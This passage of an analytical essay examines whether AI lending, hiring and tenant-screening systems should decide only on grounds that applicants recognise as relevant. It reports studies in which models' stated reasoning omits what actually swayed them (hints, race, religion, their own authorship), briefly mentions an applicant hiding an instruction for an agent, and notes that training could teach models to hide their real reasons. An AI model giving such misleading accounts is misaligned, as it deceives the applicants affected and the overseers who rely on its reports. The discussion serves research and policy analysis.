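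Courts haven't yet settled how these words apply to a phone. The lender could argue that an expensive phone is a sign of wealth and therefore of economic circumstances. But the directive's examples are evidence of income, assets, debts and other financial commitments, and a lender that can ask for a payslip would struggle to show that it needs to know about phones. Using the time of day when someone applies seems even harder to defend. The rule may not cover the German furniture shop, however, because the directive exempts some interest-free deals in which a large online shop gives customers up to 14 days to pay.

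The directive's stated aims are to prevent irresponsible lending and keep people out of debts they can't manage, and its limits on data also protect privacy. Lawmakers didn't say that borrowers are owed reasons they can recognize as relevant. Still, a borrower would recognize nearly all the information the directive permits. Some people with short credit histories, whom the furniture shop could accept only because of their digital footprint, may find it harder to borrow under these limits.

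### Where the law stops at disclosure

| Decision | Limit on the grounds | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| By a public agency | Must serve the statute's purpose | Officials hold power for that purpose only |
| US hiring | Must be job-related if a protected group loses out | Needless barriers to Black workers |
| US car insurance | Many states excuse certain misfortunes | Blameless people shouldn't pay more |
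| EU consumer loans | Mainly financial information | Unmanageable debt, privacy |
| US consumer loans | No protected traits | Discrimination |
| US renting | No protected traits | Discrimination |

In the last two rows, the law deals with odd but predictive factors mostly through notices.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that governments face the strictest rules partly because people can't take their case to a competing government. The same concern may help explain why lawmakers regulate car insurance so closely, since nearly every US state makes drivers buy it. But it doesn't explain the gap in US law on lending and renting. A person can do without a car more easily than without a home, and every landlord in town may reject a renter with a bad screening score.

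The form of a rule matters most when a decision-maker finds a new factor. US lending law lists what lenders can't use, so they may use an applicant's phone, typing speed or anything else that predicts default until someone shows that it discriminates or persuades lawmakers to ban it. The European directive describes what lenders may use, so a lender there has to show that the phone fits that description. An applicant in Lyon could therefore object to the factor itself without first proving, as she would have to in Denver, that it was a proxy for her race or sex.

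## Can anyone tell which reasons an AI system acted on?

A law that limits a lender to relevant grounds does little unless somebody can find out which grounds the lender used. Anyone can read the points in the invented lender's four-line table. But many real models combine hundreds of inputs that affect one another, and a language model has no such table.

### Two ways to explain a score

One common method, attribution, divides the result among the factors that went into it. The lender's score is a sum of points, so the subtraction behind the applicant's refusal letter is already a form of attribution. It shows that most of the gap comes from her phone and email address.

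Subtraction stops working when one factor's effect depends on another. Suppose a more complex model took 10 points off only if someone had both a cheap phone and less than three years in a job. If we swap her phone for a better one first, she gets all 10 points back, and changing her time in the job adds nothing more. If we change her time in the job first, changing the phone adds nothing. A popular solution, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, tries the factors in every order and averages the results, so each factor gets 5 points. Although this seems to divide the blame fairly, it doesn't show her that changing either factor alone would bring back all 10.

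The other method looks for a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal. The applicant needed 8 more points, and a program has to compare the size of an 8-point change on one factor with that of an 8-point change on another, usually by dividing each change by the factor's typical spread among applicants. The spreads below are invented.

| Factor | Compared with people just above the pass mark | Typical spread | 8 points divided by the spread |
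|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | −1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Debt relative to income | −1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Time in job | +1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Type of phone and email address | −8 | 4 | 2.0 |

By this measure, the smallest change is to her time in the job. If applicants earn a point for every three months, the lender could truthfully write that she would have got the loan with two more years in her job, and the letter wouldn't mention her phone. Under attribution, however, her phone is the main problem, and her time in the job is the only factor on which she scored better than the people who passed.

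In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) distinguish two kinds of explanation by their purpose. The principal reasons that US credit law requires work more like a justification, because they tell an applicant what counted against her, while a counterfactual explanation tells her what she could change to reverse the decision. A search for the easiest change might even hide the fact that the decision depended mostly on something she can't change, such as her race. To judge whether a lender used relevant grounds, she mainly needs the principal reasons.

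Both kinds of explanation depend on assumptions that often fail. One is that a person can change one factor without affecting the others. A man who learns that he needs another $5,000 of income might find a better-paid job, but his time in the job would start again from zero, and the lender might refuse him again. Another is that the spread of the data shows which changes are comparable. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could explain the same refusal differently.

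Barocas and colleagues also point out that an explanation doesn't account for the rest of a person's life. The applicant might turn down a job with better health insurance to collect her two years' worth of points. The advice also assumes the model will stay the same, more of a good thing always helps, and the only possible answers are yes and no. A model could count two to four years in a job in someone's favor but five years against her. A lender that charges different interest rates could tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan but not how to qualify for a cheap one.

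Whoever chooses which reasons to mention therefore has some power over the applicant. To choose well for her, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, which would invade her privacy. The lender could instead let her try out changes on its website, but with enough tries she could work out the whole model, which few lenders would want. Barocas and colleagues think lenders should at least have to disclose how they choose the reasons.

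A scoring model's reasons can still be known. Both answers about the applicant are correct, and she could see that if she had the whole table. The problem arises when a model is too big to show anyone in full and somebody has to choose what to show.

### When the phone is gone but its influence isn't

Suppose the lender gives in to complaints, deletes the phone from its data and retrains the scoring program. Its website still records the width of each visitor's screen so that pages display properly. Most people with the applicant's type of phone have the same narrow screen, and few other people do. The program will now use screen width as a proxy for the phone, because screen width predicts default for the same reason the phone did.

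Attribution wouldn't reveal this. It would correctly show that the applicant lost most of her points because of screen width and that the phone wasn't among the inputs. The lender could find out by comparing refusal rates before and after the change. If it refused 60 percent of people with her type of phone before and still refuses 57 percent, removing the phone from the inputs has made very little difference.

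Sometimes the substitute is an improvement. If the lender considered applicants' savings instead of the phone, it might refuse nearly the same people, but for a reason they would recognize as relevant. In that case, the phone was probably a proxy for savings.

Proxies are harder to remove from ordinary writing than from a table, where a column can be deleted. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a section about activities, interests and community work, which either hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds or gave no hint. Some hints were more obvious than others, and every version listed English as the only language. Asked to name the candidate's background, nine language models gave the intended one about 76 percent of the time overall and every time when the clues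 were obvious. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 percent across models.

The models could detect a candidate's background, but Chen and Xiao found no sign that they used it. When the same models scored the résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. Finding a proxy therefore shows that a factor could influence a decision, but showing that it does requires a separate test.

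### What a model writes about its own reasons

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A lender could read it to see which reasons affected a decision, but only if the text is a faithful explanation of how the model reached that decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-authors gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark suggesting that the user favors a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a thorough-looking explanation doesn't guarantee that the model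 has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young gave 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint to 12 models, most of them newer, whose weights anyone can download. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7 percent of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's training method mattered more than its size.

In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. This matters for refusal letters because a lender that kept only the final answer would often lose the true reason, even when the model had written it down.

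The exact percentages are not very reliable. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a different set of cues and found that DeepSeek-R1 described their influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning. Such training seems to help, but not enough to make a model's written reasoning reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no planted hints, including from models trained to reason.

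There may also be less to read in future, because the most capable models of late 2026 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Changing one detail in the file

Exam questions are very different from loan applications, because a hint gives the model an answer, whereas a detail in someone's file might only tip a close decision. A more direct test is to give a model two copies of a file that differ in one detail and see whether it decides differently. If it does so often enough to rule out chance, the detail mattered, regardless of how the model explains its decisions.

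Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates each, drawing on real US job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a name more common among Black Americans and the other a name more common among White Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, picked candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the later models significantly favored those names, and most favored Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear difference.

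These gaps are small, but the test was also very simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models that looked fair in a simple test stopped looking fair when the instructions included realistic details, such as a company description from its careers page or an order to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates, even though the models were told not to discriminate. The models also favored anonymous candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college, aType of proxy for race that remains when an employer removes names.

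Karvonen and Marks looked at the conditions where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out reasons and their decisions showed a clear gap by race or gender. They found no mention of race or gender in those reasons. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning didn't mention either in any of the 63 cases.

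*Biases in the Blind Spot* reports the same problem with loans. One test varied the information about the applicant's religion in 2,500 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed between versions, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, adding a sentence about religion reversed the decision, and the model justified both decisions by the same debt-to-income ratio. It justified the rejection by calling the debt too high to overlook, and the approval by reasoning that the applicant's good credit outweighed it. An applicant given the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part, because debt is one of the most recognizable reasons a lender can give.

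Details unrelated to race, sex or religion can also affect an AI's decisions. In the same experiments, two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved applications more often when they were written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and generally did not cite the tone.

Which program wrote the text has a much larger effect. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Several language models each wrote a new summary for the top of each résumé, based on the rest of it, and then chose between their own summary and the human one. After allowing for differences in quality, the major models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. A gap of 82 points means a model picks its own text about 91 times in 100.

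In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or letting smaller models vote as well, reduced this preference by 17 to 63 percent.

This is close to a pure case for the recognition requirement. The candidates in each pair have the same qualifications, and the preference doesn't depend on race or sex, so an ordinary discrimination audit would miss it. But hardly any candidate would accept "you wrote your own summary" as a reason for losing a job. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

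Xu and colleagues may also have enlarged the effect by showing the models only two short summaries and making them pick one. When Chen and Xiao didn't allow ties, the models in their study appeared to select minority candidates at only 39 percent of the rate for Anglo ones, which would suggest severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Much of it had come from the models' tendency to choose whichever résumé came first. Xu and colleagues dealt with that tendency by randomizing the order, but an employer that scores candidates one at a time might still see a smaller effect.

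### Running the decision again

The same kind of experiment can help explain a single decision. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behavior in a language model, edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers to each version. In one case, a model described a short piece of code wrongly in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

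A lender that used a language model could test this by running the applicant's file repeatedly and changing only her phone. Suppose the model refused her in 27 of 30 runs with her own phone and in 5 of 30 with a more expensive one. The phone clearly mattered, even if all 27 explanations mentioned her debts. But if the model refused her in 15 of 30 runs with each phone, her refusal would be partly bad luck, which the lender probably wouldn't mention in its refusal letter.

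Looking inside the model has been less useful so far. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions people can read. They asked another AI system to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behavior, and that system did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually included both the edited detail and the behavior but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

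Internal methods have done better at removing an influence that researchers already suspected. Karvonen and Marks found patterns of activity associated with race and gender in several models, neutralized them, and brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points. But they knew what to look for, and a lender would have to suspect that the phone was affecting decisions before it could do the same.

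Rerunning a decision with some details changed has the same weakness, because it tests only the details someone thinks of changing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes using a language model to read some of the files and suggest which details might matter. Even then, it is hard to change one detail without changing others, since mentioning a newer phone in an application may also make the applicant seem richer. A quality check for such side effects rejected 42 percent of the suggested factors.

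### Do people do any better?

A loan officer's reasons are hard to inspect too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The experiments with names began as tests of human employers. Gao and colleagues describe one in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants with White-sounding names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often. Few of the recruiters would probably have given the name as their reason, and some may not have known that it affected them.

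Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, thinks it is worth asking people for their reasons even if they can't report them reliably. The law requires officials to give reasons *because* people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, and it has never relied on getting an accurate description of what they were thinking. In a large organization, there often isn't one person whose thinking could be described, since some people set the goals, others write the rules and others apply them.

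On this view, reasons are useful because they let colleagues look for cases in which a rule would go wrong before anyone applies it, and let staff tell when to make an exception. A police officer can apply a fixed alcohol limit for drivers without understanding where the number came from. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation already takes into account. Similarly, a loan officer who sees only a score of 52 can't tell whether it already counts the applicant's repayment record in her favor.

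Other people can also check a stated reason against later decisions. If a loan officer says she refused someone because his debts were 40 percent of his income, a colleague can ask why she approved somebody else at 40 percent. The same check would catch the model that gave one debt ratio as grounds for both a refusal and an approval. Asking the loan officer for her reasons can change how she decides, because she may remember what she said and try to decide consistently with it next time. It wouldn't have that effect on a language model that starts afresh with every file.

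Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that machines should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. One is when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail. We can often make sense of a person's mistake by asking what she wanted and believed, but to understand a technical fault, someone has to examine how the machine works. The language models that gave weight to a loan application's ID number seem to be an example, because the goal of avoiding bad loans doesn't explain why the number affected their decisions.

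This seems a better argument than the claim that people are generally more honest about their reasons, for which the evidence is weak. People's mistakes are at least partly familiar, so a supervisor knows to watch for favoritism, tiredness and prejudice. She knows much less about what to watch for in a language model, and a plausible explanation from the model gives her no reason to look.

A machine is easier to test than a person, though. In an afternoon, a lender can run the same woman's application through its model 30 times with one phone and 30 times with another, so it has a poor excuse for not knowing whether the phone mattered. It couldn't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember her. The applicant can't run the test herself, because she doesn't have access to the lender's system.

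## What would such a duty require of an AI agent that makes decisions about people?

A scoring model gets the same few facts about everyone, which somebody chose in advance, but an AI agent can look for more. Suppose a landlord is renting out an apartment for $1,500 a month, and 40 people apply. He gives an agent access to his email and the web and writes, "Find me a reliable tenant who won't be any trouble. I'd like it settled by Friday." The agent reads the applications, looks people up, writes to some of them, picks one and turns down the other 39.

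The landlord has given the agent a goal but no criteria, so the agent has to come up with its own. The strict version of the recognition requirement would limit it to criteria the applicants agree to, and the moderate version to criteria they could reasonably agree to. The whole-rule version would require the criteria to form a rule the landlord could justify to the people he turns away.

### Cutting the list

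The agent first drops everyone who earns less than three times the rent, which leaves 25 people. It then drops 13 whose applications look weak, partly because they are short or badly written.

Income easily passes the moderate version, although the income cutoff might not. A man who earns $4,400 a month and has paid $1,600 in rent for five years without missing a month could reasonably object that he has shown he can afford the place. Bad writing fails, because a plumber's spelling is very weak evidence of whether he'll pay.

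An agent could try the strict version more easily than a lender could, since the agent could email all 40 people a list of proposed criteria within a minute. But their answers wouldn't help much. If the 40 people resembled the respondents in Kiviat's survey about lending, about ten would reject even the use of rent payments.

The whole-rule version looked lenient when the lender had a points table, but it is more demanding here because the agent may not have a rule. It might drop one application for being short and keep another short one because the applicant is a dentist. To have a rule he can justify, the landlord would have to make the agent settle its criteria before it reads any applications and then apply them to everyone. But he wants to hand over the job without having to think about criteria.

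### What the agent finds online

The agent searches the web for the remaining 12 people. Four of them stand out.

| Applicant | Income relative to rent | Rent record | Found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 3.4 times | Six years, always on time | Her review of a landlord who left the heating broken for a month |
| Driver | 3.1 times | Four years, always on time | An eviction lawsuit against him |
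| Nurse | 3.3 times | Five years, one late payment | Nothing |
| Accountant | 3.9 times | Two years, always on time | A photo of him finishing a marathon |

The landlord didn't ask for any of the facts in the last column. A scoring model couldn't have used the chef's review, because it has no input for reviews. But once the agent has opened the page, the review is part of the text its language model uses to rank the applicants. Telling the model to ignore the review may not be enough, since models in the résumé experiments favored some groups even when told not to discriminate.

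The review is a hard case for the moderate version. The chef can see why a landlord who wants no trouble would care about it, but she could reasonably say that reporting broken heating doesn't make her a bad tenant. The review's relevance depends on the landlord's goal. It has little to do with whether she will pay the rent and look after the apartment, but it may well predict whether she will complain. To exclude it, a defender of the requirement has to argue that landlords shouldn't select for tenants who put up with broken heating. That argument depends on which goals are proper, which the recognition requirement doesn't settle.

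The driver would expect a landlord to care about an eviction lawsuit, so the moderate version allows the agent to consider it. But the court dismissed the case, and the dismissal doesn't appear on the page the agent found.

The agent might treat the marathon as a sign of discipline. Even this seemingly harmless credit to the accountant hurts the other applicants' chances, because there is only one apartment. The requirement therefore has to cover points in an applicant's favor too.

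The whole-rule version could allow web searches if the agent ran them on every applicant. The landlord would still have to justify the searches to applicants who share a name with a criminal and to those who have written more online.

### Writing to the applicants

Unlike a scoring model, an agent can ask the affected person questions. For example, it can write to the driver about the lawsuit and, ten minutes later, receive the court's order dismissing it. Under the moderate version, asking is also a way to learn whether an applicant could accept a factor, because she can object and the agent can consider her reasons, although it would then be judging objections to its own criteria.

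The agent can also pick up new criteria from the correspondence. Suppose it moves people up the list if they answer within an hour. The nurse works nights and replies at 4 p.m. Quick replies may predict prompt payment, but she didn't know the agent was timing her. She could reasonably accept a deadline of noon on Thursday if the agent told her about it. This would also suit the landlord, who only needs answers by Friday.

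### Four good tenants and one apartment

The agent chooses the accountant. He has the highest income, but all four can afford the rent, and the chef has a much longer record of paying it. There may be no clear winner on the grounds they could all accept. If the agent must still pick someone, a small detail such as the marathon could settle it.

The moderate version would favor drawing lots among the four or taking whoever applied first. The whole-rule version would allow either, and perhaps also let the landlord pick the finalist he likes best, as long as he gave everyone a fair chance to become a finalist. The strict version would rule out all of these methods if even one finalist objected. The landlord might dislike a lottery because he asked for the best tenant, but there may be no clear best among four people who would all pay on time.

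During the week, the agent also made hundreds of minor choices, such as which subject line to use or whether to suggest Tuesday or Wednesday for a viewing. Requiring recognizable reasons for all of them would be absurd. A workable test is to require them only when a different choice could have changed who got a viewing or the apartment. The order in which the agent reads applications normally doesn't matter, but if it stops after finding 12 good ones, the order may determine whether the last applicant has any chance.

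### Agents that already screen people

*‘Autonomy is earned’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dwelly, a British company that buys letting agencies and manages more than 17,000 properties, already uses agents for much of this work. Before April 2026, a person was involved in every step of letting a home. By September, the company estimated that its agents completed about 55 percent of the steps alone. The agents decide when applications are strong enough to send to the landlord, read the landlord's reply, tell each applicant the outcome and ask the successful applicant for a deposit.

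Dwelly has a person confirm decisions with real consequences for someone, such as dropping an applicant. People usually choose which applications the landlord sees, but the software chooses about 20 percent of the time. For an applicant, not reaching the landlord is as bad as a refusal, so the recognition requirement would matter most for this choice. Having a person confirm decisions might not protect applicants much, because the system refers about 25 items per letting to a person and almost half are one-click approvals.

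Dwelly's software used to have a fixed rule to move on if the chosen applicant hadn't paid the deposit within 48 hours. The agent now sends a reminder after 12 hours and considers whether she is still interested, since she may just be traveling. This is kinder to a traveler, but she can't as easily know how long she has to pay.

Other products vary in how much they do. StackAI's *Enterprise-Grade AI for Tenant Screening Services* advertises agents that verify applications, analyze credit, background and income data, and write "compliant decision reports". *Tenant Application Screening*, from the surveyors' professional body RICS, describes tools that give applicants a risk score or a traffic-light rating and leave the landlord to interpret it. An applicant with a gap in their rental history might be rated "medium risk". According to SmarterArticles' *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026),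 the property company Essex uses an agent called Eva to greet prospective renters in California. The greeting is trivial unless the conversation starts to affect who gets a viewing.

Employers use software such as Eightfold's to score job candidates. In lending, applicants may soon have agents too. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 63 percent of US adults would let an agent compare credit offers for them.

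### What developers tell their models

Suppose the landlord also tells the agent to skip anyone who has complained about a landlord. The agent's response may depend partly on how its developer wants the underlying model to behave.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, distinguishes "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone else. If Claude is a landlord's agent, the landlord is a principal, and an applicant Claude emails normally isn't. Claude should still care about her wellbeing and be honest and considerate toward her, but it shouldn't represent her interests, just as it wouldn't represent the other side in a negotiation.

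Claude should generally follow a business's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate reason, even an unstated one. It should give the business less benefit of the doubt when the instructions could do more harm, and refuse to act illegally or seriously harm others. Wanting to avoid disputes is a plausible reason, so Claude might well skip the chef.

She might be better protected if she used a chat window on the landlord's website, because she could then count as a "user". Askell and colleagues list things Claude should by default never do to users, whatever a business tells it. The list includes helping with illegal discrimination against them, but it doesn't mention complaints about heating.

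The honesty rule covers the chef either way. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, though it may withhold information. It could decline to tell her why she was rejected, but it couldn't cite her income if the real reason was the review. The rule doesn't require the real reason to be one she would recognize as relevant.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised rules rest on five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. That could help the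 applicants, since a conscientious letting agent wouldn't consider marathons.

But the user's wishes carry a lot of weight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new rules and found that OpenAI had moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override. The landlord's task might lead 12 people to take time off work for viewings when only four have a real chance, and he could perhaps tell the agent to disregard that side effect.

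OpenAI also warns against a model "substituting its own judgment" for people's. An agent would be doing this if it secretly ignored the landlord's instruction because the chef couldn't accept it. It could instead ask the landlord, "This would exclude people who reported broken heating. Is that what you want?" He can answer in a few seconds, and he may never have thought about heating. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be able to voice concerns while respecting its principals' reasonable decisions.

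Neither company's rules guarantee how a model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between such rules and models' behavior. For example, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* calls Anthropic's document an alignment tool, not a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability, so an applicant couldn't sue over it.

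Anthropic's customers must also follow its *Usage Policy*, which sets separate requirements for uses with a high risk of harm. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes companies' terms, the version in force since November 12, 2026 requires review by a qualified person and disclosure of AI use when AI makes recommendations about housing, jobs or credit. In an earlier update, Anthropic said the high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. If that is still true, they would probably cover the agent's email to the chef but might not cover a ranking that only the landlord sees, even though the ranking is the reason she doesn't get the apartment.

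### Safeguards and what they cost

The most predictable safeguard is a fixed list of permitted grounds, such as income, rent record, references and move-in date. It would rule out the review, the marathon and the spelling, and applicants could read it in advance. But the agent would also have to ignore useful facts that nobody had thought to list, such as two referees with the same phone number. The landlord could add "signs of fraud" to the list, but an agent could count many things as signs of fraud. Familiar grounds can also lead to discrimination. PYMNTS reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending.

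Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules but accept that rules make more sense when mistakes are so serious that people need to predict and check what a model does. Choosing tenants seems to fit this fairly well. The decisions are important to the people affected, and they are similar enough for someone to write a sensible list of relevant reasons.

As a safeguard, the landlord could also use the repeated test that could show a lender whether a phone mattered. The model would rank the 12 finalists 30 times with everything the agent found and 30 times with only the permitted facts. If it assesses each person separately, that makes 720 runs, which would cost $14.40 at two cents a run. A simpler design has one agent gather information and fill in a form, and a second agent rank the finalists using only the form. The second agent can't be swayed by a review it never sees,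 but the review might still affect how the first agent fills in the form.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check between its "dots", agents that run all the time, and their actions, along with rules that users can set themselves. The check is meant to keep the user in control, but a landlord or regulator could ask for a similar one before an agent turns somebody down.

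A duty to disclose unusual factors would be less restrictive. The agent could use the review but would have to tell both the landlord and the chef that it had counted against her. She could then dispute it, and the landlord might be embarrassed enough to disregard it. The disclosure should be based on the test that compares decisions with and without the review, since a model's own account of its reasons is unreliable. Disclosure would cost little to run, but it would lead to more arguments with rejected applicants, and somebody would have to define "unusual".

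Letting people respond before the decision would most clearly help in the driver's case. If the agent gives the finalists 24 hours to respond and the apartment stands empty for an extra day, the landlord loses $50 in rent. People who write well, or have an AI that does, may gain an unfair advantage. Someone could also hide an instruction in a document telling the agent to rank them first. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat such text as information, not as a command.

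The agent could also refer the decision to a person. Paying someone $30 an hour to spend ten minutes on each of the 12 finalists would cost $60. The repeated runs and the extra day would bring the landlord's total to about $124, or 0.7 percent of a year's rent.

The reviewer may not add much, though. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* cites an experiment in which landlords given simulated screening reports relied mainly on the score, even though the underlying records often contained important context, such as the dismissal of an eviction lawsuit. A reviewer who saw only the driver's low ranking would probably confirm it. The landlord could reduce this risk by showing the reviewer the court's order before the ranking.

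What a company tests for also matters. Dwelly has people do a task until the AI "consistently makes better decisions", according to its co-founder, quoted by Constantin. If "better" means fewer empty homes and less unpaid rent, an agent that quietly avoided everyone who had ever complained could pass the test.

### The case against building it in

A requirement to use only familiar grounds could hurt the people who have the least to show on them. Suppose another applicant has just moved to the country and has no rent record. The agent finds that she ran a community kitchen for six years and never overspent its budget. This is an unusual factor for a tenancy decision, but it may be the best evidence of her reliability. If the agent had to ignore it, the apartment would go to someone with a longer record. A ban that covered only unfavorable facts wouldn't solve this, because the credit she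 gets for the kitchen counts against the other applicants. If the agent instead disclosed the factor and let the others respond, it could at least still use the information.

The requirement could also teach models to hide their reasons. Suppose a developer trains a model by giving low marks to explanations that mention online reviews. If the developer grades only the explanations, the model can improve its marks equally well by making fairer decisions or by making the same decisions and writing about income instead. If it changes only its explanations, the chef would be worse off than with an agent that openly held her review against her. The developer would do better to test the decisions themselves, with and without the review.

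Someone also has to decide what counts as relevant. If developers do it, a few companies could set the grounds for choosing tenants in many countries. Yet in the surveys, people disagreed even about factors as ordinary as past addresses. Integrity Institute thinks documents like Anthropic's should engage more with human rights principles and established business practices. Developers could go further and let lawmakers or housing regulators write the list of permitted grounds, so the model only has to follow it. A landlord in one city might then have to ignore a fact that a landlord elsewhere could use, but tenants could vote out the people who wrote the list.

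Landlords might object that nobody demands this of them when they choose tenants themselves. A landlord with one apartment can pick a fellow marathon runner without explaining why, and the other applicants can try elsewhere. But if thousands of landlords use the same agent and it ranks runners higher, other applicants may have nowhere else to try. The case for the duty is therefore stronger for the agent's supplier than for a landlord with one apartment.
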